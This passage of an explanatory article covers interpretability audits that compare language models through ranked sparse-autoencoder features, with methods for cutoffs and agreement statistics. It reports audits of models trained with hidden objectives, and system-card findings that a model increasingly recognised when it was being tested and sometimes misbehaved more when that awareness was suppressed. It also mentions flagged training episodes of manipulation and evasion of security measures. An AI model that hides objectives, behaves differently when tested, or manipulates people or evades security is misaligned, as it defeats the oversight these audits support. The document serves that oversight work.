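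One audit trained three hidden objectives into versions of Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. It ranked the features of the second dictionary by the difference in mean activation between transcripts that express the objective and matched controls, then recorded the rank of the highest-ranked feature related to the objective. On the Mistral versions, it repeated this with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and with a crosscoder trained jointly on Mistral and Llama.

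If we treat the mean ranks as if they were single results, the verdict changes with the cutoff:

| Method | Mean rank ± standard deviation | Reader stops at 5 | Stops at 10 | Stops at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas with second dictionary | 1 ± 0 | found | found | found |
| Crosscoder | 9 ± 5 | missed | found | found |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 12 ± 6 | missed | missed | found |

A reader who checks 20 features would consider all three methods successful, and one who checks five would trust only the atlas. But nobody audits an average. Each run's figure is already a mean over the three objectives, and the standard deviation describes the spread between three such runs. The crosscoder's runs could have averaged 4, 9 and 14, for example, which gives exactly 9 ± 5. Very different individual ranks could lie behind those averages. All the ranks below are invented, but they fit the published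 figures:

| Method and pattern | Ranks in the three runs | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, even | 4, 4, 4; 9, 9, 9; 14, 14, 14 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Crosscoder, uneven | 1, 1, 10; 1, 1, 25; 2, 3, 37 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Autoencoder, even | 6, 6, 6; 12, 12, 12; 18, 18, 18 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Autoencoder, uneven | 1, 1, 16; 1, 1, 34; 2, 2, 50 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

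The ordinary autoencoder might never put the right feature in the top five, or it might do so in two thirds of cases. If its ranks varied widely and the crosscoder's all stayed close to their average, the autoencoder would beat the crosscoder at a cutoff of 5 despite its worse average. The atlas is the only method whose rank in every case can be worked out from its average, because ranks can average 1 only if all of them are 1.

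The atlas's advantage may come partly from its training data rather than its design. Its second dictionary was trained on a few hundred transcripts, many of which express the planted objective, whereas each baseline was trained on 400 million tokens. A dictionary trained on text about one dessert brand is likely to have a prominent feature for that brand. The researchers also paired each training seed with its own set of prompts, so the standard deviations combine variation from seeds and prompts.

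The atlas falls from first place to last on a second measure in the same comparison, which uses a fixed cutoff. For the six highest-ranked features, the researchers divided mean activation on the objective's transcripts by mean activation on the controls. The median ratio was 10.7 for the crosscoder, 9.7 for the ordinary autoencoder and 8.5 for the atlas. A feature can have a high ratio because it separates the two sets of transcripts, even if it is unrelated to the objective itself, so the ratios don't contradict the ranks, but an auditor who saw only the ratios would prefer the crosscoder.

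The researchers also used the top six features to suppress the hidden objectives. Subtracting those features' directions while the model wrote its answer cut the share of answers that expressed the objective from 100 percent to zero. Since they always used six, we don't know whether the top feature alone would have been enough.

A separate experiment on refusals varied the cutoff, steering with the top 1, 5 or 10 atlas features that distinguish refusing from complying. The refusal rate on harmful requests rose with the number of features. With ten, it went from 28 to 58 percent in Mistral and from 74 to 98 percent in Qwen. Testing only the top feature would have understated the group's effect in this experiment.

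### A comparison that uses no cutoff

The researchers also use the atlas to compare whole models without a feature list. For each of the 65,536 features, they take the logarithm of the length of its direction in a given model. This gives one vector per model, and they compare two models by the cosine similarity of their vectors. In the atlas that excluded Mistral, models from the training panel averaged 0.83 to 0.84 when attached again as if they were new, and Mistral averaged 0.71. Qwen averaged 0.34 in the atlas that excluded Qwen.

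Near-ties at a boundary can't affect this measure, since there is no boundary. It has a chance level of its own, though, and that level isn't zero. If the entries of two otherwise unrelated vectors have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, their expected cosine similarity is approximately

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

Two uncorrelated lists already have a cosine similarity of 0.8 when each list's mean is twice its standard deviation. The similarity also depends on units, because making every direction in one model ten times as long adds the same constant to all its entries. This generally changes the cosine but not the order of the features. A similarity of 0.71 is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

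In a second measurement, the researchers replaced each model's activations with the atlas's reconstruction and measured how far the next-word predictions shifted. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The shift was 0.43 for Mistral and 1.25 for Qwen, so Qwen again looks further from its panel than Mistral does. When Qwen was part of the panel, its shift was only about 0.18.

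A full comparison can still miss a single important feature, because one entry among 65,536 barely affects the cosine. To find out which features differ, the researchers still use a list, saving the top 30 for each pair of models.

### Feature comparisons in system cards

Developers also compare their own models at different stages of training and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the main result was that features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, activated more often as post-training went on. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often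 and in some cases misbehaved more.

Testing whether a chosen feature's activation rises, or whether suppressing it changes the model's behaviour, doesn't require a cutoff. The cutoff matters for the stronger claim that awareness of being tested was among the main things that changed. Five evaluation features among the ten largest increases would support that claim much better than five among the largest thousand.

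Another system card from Anthropic has separate sections for "unsupervised model diffing" and "targeted feature monitoring". Unsupervised diffing can reveal unexpected changes, but auditors have to decide how far down the ranking to read. Monitoring features chosen in advance avoids that decision but misses changes in any other feature.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. They write on the Transformer Circuits Thread that reading transcripts through feature activations remains unwieldy. They have since tried averaging the model's activations over each conversational turn before applying the autoencoder. This gives one feature list per turn instead of one per token, so a top-50 cutoff would keep 50 features for an entire answer.

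Some monitoring uses a percentile cutoff where an audit would use a top-k cutoff. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that flagged training transcripts with feature activations in the 99th percentile and uncovered episodes of manipulation and of getting around security measures. A percentile works well for choosing which transcripts to read, but it can hide a change between two models. If an auditor recalculates the 99th percentile for each model, about 1 percent of transcripts exceed it in both, even if the feature is twice as strong in the second. Setting the threshold on the first model and applying it to the second would reveal the increase.

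In the card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the finished model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. This result compares two kinds of text within one model, so it does not show whether the features involved would also rank at the top of another model's list.

### What the audits report

The research audits document their cutoffs better than the reasons for them. All four state how many features they kept or examined, but none gives a rule for ties when describing its ranking. Ties are unlikely to matter when features are ranked by averages over many tokens, because those averages are seldom exactly equal. They could matter for the *AuditBench* tool at any token where fewer than 50 features are active.

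A larger gap is in testing seeds, since only the atlas researchers retrained their dictionaries. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several models per dataset from different seeds, and *AuditBench* repeated each agent's investigation 16 times, but both used a single dictionary. These repeats can't show whether another dictionary would have put different features on the list.

| Audit | Cutoff k | Candidate pool | Rule for ties | Seeds | Other cutoffs |
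|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000, then 40, then 10 | 2.1 million features | None described | One dictionary; three seeds for most fine-tuned models | Not tested, but the ranks of the final ten are given for two sets of prompts |
| Vetter and colleagues | 200 increases and 200 decreases per field | 131,000 or 262,000 features, of which 7 to 27 percent changed | None described | One fixed seed | Not tested |
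| *AuditBench* | 50 per token | One public dictionary, filtered after the cutoff | None described | One dictionary; 16 agent runs per model and tool | Eleven coherence thresholds; no test of the 50 |
| *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* | None for the rank test; 6 for suppression | 4,096 features for the rank test; 65,536 in the atlas | None described | Three, each with its own prompts | 1, 5 and 10 for steering refusals |

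## A procedure for comparing feature rankings in an audit

None of these audits tested whether changing the cutoff would change the result of a comparison between models. An auditor can test this with the nine steps below. No published feature audit appears to have followed all of them, so the numerical settings are only suggestions.

1. State the target. Write down the question that the comparison should answer, such as whether two models rely on the same features when users ask for medical advice, and choose a ranking score that fits it. An overlap can only be misleadingly high or low relative to a target.
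2. Fix feature identity and the candidate pool. Decide which dictionary or matching rule to use and which features are eligible, and apply every filter before the cutoff. A filter chosen after seeing the lists can change both the overlap and the level expected by chance.
3. Save every feature's score on every prompt, and use a cutoff only to decide which features people read. The auditor can then recompute the rankings at any depth, or for any subset of prompts, without running the models again. For two models, 1,000 prompts and 16,384 features, this takes about 33 million numbers, or 131 megabytes at four bytes each.
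4. Leave features that never activate unranked, and never break ties by index. End each list at its last active feature. If active features are tied, separate them with a second score or average over their possible orders. In simulations by Corsi and Urbano, ties added an average uncertainty of 0.07 to RBO at p = 0.9 when at most 40 percent of items were tied, and 0.27 when more than 60 percent were.
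5. Plot the agreement curve over a grid of cutoffs fixed in advance, such as 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. Below 10, a single feature changes the agreement by more than 0.1. The grid should end well before the size of the pool, where agreement is always 1.
6. Report RBO at two or three values of p that emphasise different depths, such as 0.9, 0.98 and 0.99, with bounds that cover both ties and unseen features. Corsi and Urbano advise always computing the total residual and reporting it next to the estimate when it is large enough to matter.
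7. Compare the result with the chance level, the seed baseline and rankings from other prompts. An overlap of 0.6 is low if one model reaches 0.9 with itself on new prompts, but high if it reaches only 0.65.
8. Look up named safety-relevant features, whatever their rank. Choose them before ranking, and report each one's rank and score in both models. Measures of the whole ranking barely react when a single feature moves.
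9. Confirm important differences by intervention. Strengthen or suppress the feature, and compare the effect with that of random features from the same list. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a feature's rank and its effect, so a large change in rank may have no influence on behaviour.

### Repeat measurements as a baseline

Geneticists had the same problem as in the seventh step when different laboratories produced different lists of active genes. In *Multiple Lab Comparison of Microarray Platforms*, Irizarry, Warren and colleagues (2004) sent identical samples to ten laboratories, which used three competing technologies to measure the activity of thousands of genes. Each laboratory measured everything twice. They ranked the genes by how much their activity differed between two samples, then plotted the share of genes that two lists had in common against the length of the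 lists. Their correspondence-at-the-top (CAT) plot is the same as an agreement curve.

When one laboratory repeated its measurements, its two top-100 lists shared 65 percent of their genes. It shared 52 to 60 percent with the four other laboratories that used the same technology. An overlap of 60 percent between laboratories was therefore close to the most that could be expected, though it would look mediocre without the repeat measurements for comparison.

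The data also include two laboratories whose curves cross. One laboratory's agreement with itself was 0.72 for the top 25 genes, 0.68 for the top 50 and 0.50 for the top 100, while the other's was 0.44, 0.72 and 0.81. This second laboratory ranked eighth of the ten at a cutoff of 25 but first at 50 and 100, and Irizarry and colleagues considered it the best overall. Other curves are nearly flat. *Intercenter reliability and validity of the rhesus macaque GeneChip*, a comparison of three research centres, reports agreements of 0.73, 0.71, 0.68, 0.69 and 0.71 for the top 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 genes, so any of these cutoffs would support the same conclusion.

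An auditor can copy the repeat measurements by splitting the prompts into batches. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, divided at random into 20 batches of 50, which form ten pairs. For each pair and each cutoff k, the auditor calculates two averages:

- **Same-model agreement** compares model A on the first batch with model A on the second, and does the same for model B.
- **Cross-model agreement** compares model A on the first batch with model B on the second, and model B on the first with model A on the second.

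The drop in agreement is

D(k) = same-model agreement − cross-model agreement

Both averages come from comparing rankings on different prompts, so noise from the prompts lowers both. If the auditor instead ran A and B on the same batch, their rankings would share some of that noise, and two different models could look as similar as one model compared with itself on different batches.

The ten pairs have no prompts in common, so they give ten independent values of D(k). If s is their standard deviation, an approximate 95 percent interval for the average drop is

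mean of D(k) ± 2.26 · s/√10

Prompts written from the same template should go in the same batch, because otherwise the batches are not independent. This method needs more prompts than many audits use. An auditor with 44 prompts could still split them in half at random many times and average the drops, but the spread of the results would understate the uncertainty because every split reuses the same prompts.

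### Chance levels and seed baselines

The formula k/n understates chance overlap when generic features, which respond to almost anything, fill the top ranks. To allow for them, the auditor can rank one model's features on the audit prompts and the other's on unrelated text, such as recipes. The features that appear on both lists are then mostly generic.

Gene research shows how strong this effect can be. Each spot on a gene chip has a typical brightness that recurs whenever the same technology is used. Irizarry and colleagues compared two runs from one laboratory and found a correlation of 0.98 for raw measurements, but 0.79 for changes between samples. Between this laboratory and one with a different technology, the correlations were only 0.40 and 0.44, respectively. Much of the 0.98 therefore came from the spots' typical brightness. Generic features could inflate the agreement between two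 models in the same way.

If the ranking score is a difference between two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, the auditor can also shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels separately for each model, rank the features again and measure the overlap. Plaisier, Taschereau and colleagues (2010), in *Rank–rank hypergeometric overlap*, recommend the equivalent for genes. Shuffling the samples preserves correlations between genes, which shuffling the gene names would destroy.

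These correlations can make a chance result look significant. *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway* tested groups of genes on shuffled data and found more false positives in groups whose genes were correlated, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Near-duplicate features in a large dictionary are probably correlated in the same way, so shuffling the prompt labels is safer than using the formula.

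The seed baseline depends on how the auditor decided which features count as the same in both models. If each model has its own dictionary, the auditor trains a second dictionary for one model from a different seed, then matches that model's two dictionaries by the rule used to match features between models. The overlap between the two dictionaries' top-k lists shows how much disagreement the seed alone produces. If both models share a dictionary, the auditor repeats the comparison with a dictionary trained from another seed.

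The matching rule needs a similar check. Irizarry and colleagues used public databases to match genes across technologies, and the correlation between two laboratories ranged from 0.39 to 0.44 depending on the database. Agreement was best for genes that all four available mappings could match. Replacing the default data-processing software had a much larger effect, raising one correlation between technologies from 0.13 to 0.50. In an audit, changing how the scores are computed could likewise shrink apparent differences between models.

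### A rule for reporting agreement or difference

The auditor should report agreement or difference only if it holds at every cutoff in the grid. To judge this, the auditor also sets a margin in advance, which is the smallest drop in agreement that would matter. The examples here use 0.10.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The whole interval for D(k) is below the margin at every k and with every dictionary |
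| Difference | The whole interval for D(k) is above the margin at every k and with every dictionary |
| Undetermined | Anything else |

Without a margin, an auditor could claim agreement just by using too few prompts, because the interval would be wide enough to include zero. Under this rule, the auditor reports a wide interval as "undetermined".

The verdict is "undetermined" if either of two further conditions fails. First, same-model agreement should reach a minimum, such as 0.70, at every cutoff. If noise reduces both averages almost to chance, the drop is close to zero however different the models are. Second, same-model agreement should exceed the measured chance level by more than the margin. If generic features alone produce an overlap of 0.85 and same-model agreement is 0.90, the drop can hardly exceed 0.05, so even unrelated models would pass as similar.

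The rule requires one verdict to hold across the whole range of cutoffs, so it would return "undetermined" for two models with nearly the same top 20 features but quite different top 100s. An auditor who cares only about the top 20 can say so in the target and end the grid at 20. An auditor who thinks of this narrower claim only after seeing the results needs to test it on new prompts.

### Comparing every pair of cutoffs

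An agreement curve always cuts both lists at the same depth. Rank–rank hypergeometric overlap (RRHO), which Plaisier and colleagues introduced for gene lists, also compares different depths, such as the top 10 of one list with the top 50 of the other. For every pair of cutoffs, it counts the shared genes and calculates how likely an overlap at least that large would be by chance. The results form a heat map, with one list's cutoff on each axis.

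The unequal cutoffs help an auditor see how far missing features have moved. In the earlier example, eight features dropped out of the top ten between models A and B, and the auditor can check whether those eight are still in B's top 50.

Geneticists wanted such methods because fixed thresholds had made their results look inconsistent. *Can subtle changes in gene expression be consistently detected* compared five measurement technologies on the same genes, and only two genes passed the threshold on all five. The paper attributes the low overlap mainly to the fixed threshold, because the technologies agreed more closely on how the genes ranked than on which genes passed.

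One known fault of RRHO is that the colours on its map show statistical significance rather than strength of agreement. Cahill, Huo and colleagues (2018), in *Improved identification of concordant and discordant gene expression signatures*, warn that with enough genes the entire map can appear significant. They added an option to colour the map by strength of association instead.

The original method also fails to detect genes that rise in one study and fall in the other. It always counts from the top of both lists, so a cutoff among the falling genes includes all the rising and unchanged ones. Cahill and colleagues changed the method to count from whichever end of each list is relevant, and released it as RRHO2. They then reanalysed brain data from men and women with depression, for which an earlier study had reported no overlap. The new map showed many genes changing in opposite directions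 in men and women, although the effect appeared modest on the strength measure. The same problem could arise in audits that rank features by change, because one kind of fine-tuning may strengthen a feature that another weakens.

Another problem is that RRHO performs thousands of overlapping tests and highlights the most significant one. Plaisier and colleagues found that a standard correction for this was too lenient compared with shuffling the samples. For lists of 5,000 genes, with cutoffs 50 places apart, one map took about 15 seconds on their computer and 1,000 shuffled maps took about four hours. A newer package, *RedRibbon*, is designed to be faster and can adjust the result for correlations between genes.

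RRHO doesn't solve the problem of features at zero either. In *Repeated TLR7 activation induces cell type- and brain region-specific transcriptome changes*, a study of mouse brains, the researchers removed genes with an average activity of zero in both groups before running RRHO2. Auditors should do the same with inactive features. They should also avoid comparing maps with different pool sizes, because the significance values depend on list length.

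The scores are still needed alongside heat maps and CAT plots. *Mining SOM expression portraits* notes that two lists can share half their genes while the evidence for the other half differs greatly between them. The auditor can plot the scores of unmatched features next to the agreement curve to see whether they narrowly missed the other list or are almost inactive in the other model.

### A worked example

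In this invented example, a company fine-tunes a chat model on its customer service transcripts. The auditors want to know whether the original and fine-tuned models rely on the same features when an honest answer could lose the company a sale. They write 1,000 prompts, apply one dictionary of 16,384 features to both models, and rank the features by mean activation. Before seeing any scores, they fix the grid, the margin (0.10) and the minimum same-model agreement (0.70). About 3,000 features activate in at least one model and more than 2,500 activate in each, so the lists contain no inactive features.

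On all 1,000 prompts together, the models share nine of their top ten features. Auditors who kept only ten features would probably report that fine-tuning had changed almost nothing. The complete results are less clear:

| Cutoff k | Agreement on all prompts | Measured chance level | Same-model agreement | Cross-model agreement | Drop and 95% interval | Result at this cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
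| 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) | Agreement |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | Agreement |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) | Undetermined |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19) | Difference |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | Difference |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | Undetermined |

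The verdict is "undetermined" because neither agreement nor difference holds at all six cutoffs. More prompts would narrow the intervals but would probably not change the verdict, since the intervals at cutoffs 20 and 100 are already on opposite sides of the margin. The chance level also explains much of the agreement at the top of the lists, which share about seven of their top ten features even when one model is given recipes.

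If shared features accumulate evenly between the cutoffs, RBO is 0.90 at p = 0.9, 0.83 at p = 0.98 and 0.79 at p = 0.99. The total bounds match these values to two decimal places, because the auditors ranked every active feature and found almost no ties. The two top-20 lists alone are consistent with any RBO from 0.55 to 0.97 at p = 0.98.

The rule doesn't require a second dictionary here, since the result could not change the verdict. But the auditors want to know whether the difference at 100 is worth pursuing, so they train a second dictionary from another seed. In that dictionary, the drop at 100 is only 0.07, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.11, so the original difference may partly reflect how the first dictionary divided up the concepts.

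The auditors had also named 12 safety-relevant features in advance. One of them, a feature for concealing information, ranks 212th in the original model and 64th in the fine-tuned one. In all 20 batches, it ranks below 150th in the original model and above 95th in the fine-tuned one, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the rise.

To test whether the feature causes the misleading answers, the auditors suppress it in the fine-tuned model. The number of misleading answers falls from 28 out of 200 to 25. Suppressing random features of similar strength gives between 23 and 30, so the test provides no evidence that this feature causes them. The auditors report that the feature rose in rank, that the suppression test did not confirm its effect, and that their verdict on the overall comparison is undetermined.

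### Objections to the procedure

More analyses can give an auditor more chances to pick a convenient result. Suppose the true drop equals the margin at all six cutoffs, so that no claim of a difference is justified. Each interval then has a 2.5 percent chance of lying entirely above the margin. If the tests were independent, an auditor who reported whichever cutoff showed a difference would have a 14 percent chance of finding one:

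1 − 0.975⁶ ≈ 0.14

When a claim of difference must hold at every cutoff, adding cutoffs makes a false claim less likely to pass. If the claim is false at even one cutoff, it has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing the test there, and therefore at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing all six. The same argument applies to false claims of agreement. However, adding cutoffs also leaves more verdicts undetermined.

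The auditor could still try several sets of prompts, filters or matching rules and report only one. Publishing a dated plan before anyone computes the scores would make this easier to detect. The report should then include every analysis in the plan.

Developers may also object that full feature scores are confidential. They can still publish the agreement at every depth, which reveals no feature names or activations. RBO without ties depends only on these values, so readers could calculate it for any p. If the developer also published the same-model and cross-model curves from each pair of batches, readers could check whether the verdict depends on the grid. Only an outside auditor with access to the scores could check whether the developer ranked the features correctly.

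The auditor can leave training extra dictionaries until last because it takes compute, whereas resampling prompts needs no training and reuses the saved scores. The auditor needs a second dictionary only if the first shows clear agreement or difference, because an undetermined verdict stays undetermined regardless of the results from other dictionaries. An auditor who can't train a second dictionary should state that the result holds for one dictionary and that its dependence on the seed is unknown.

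### Available software

An agreement curve takes only a few lines of code, but RBO with ties is easy to get wrong. Corsi and Urbano describe a popular online implementation that uses equations modified to handle ties and, as a result, gives wrong values for rankings without ties. An auditor can quickly test any package on the untied rankings f a d c b g and a f d g c e, for which the RBO estimate should be 0.703 at p = 0.8.

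Moffat and colleagues offer rbstar, a Python toolkit of about 1,000 lines that works from the command line or inside other programs. For RBO it returns a score and an upper limit. The score is the lower bound for unseen items, not the extrapolated estimate, so for the pair above it would be 0.62 instead of 0.70. The range between the score and the upper limit doesn't include the uncertainty from ties.

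As a special case, rbstar treats the order of lines in a TREC-format file as the true order if every item has the same rank and the same score. A file of features that all activate on every prompt, saved in index order, would then produce the false agreement that the fourth step is meant to prevent.

Corsi and Urbano have published code for both of their studies. The code for the first calculates the three tie variants. The code for the second adds the lowest and highest RBO that ties allow, which an auditor needs for total bounds. It also corrects the average for lists of different lengths, which are common once the auditor removes inactive features. For the lists a [b c d] and b a, the older method sets the agreement at depth 3 to 0.70, while the true average is 0.78. The difference is usually negligible for long lists.

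RRHO2 and RedRibbon are R packages for making heat maps. They were designed for genes, so an auditor has to remove the inactive features and then supply the feature rankings. The auditor also has to write code to choose the candidate pool, measure the seed baseline and apply the decision rule, because neither package does this.
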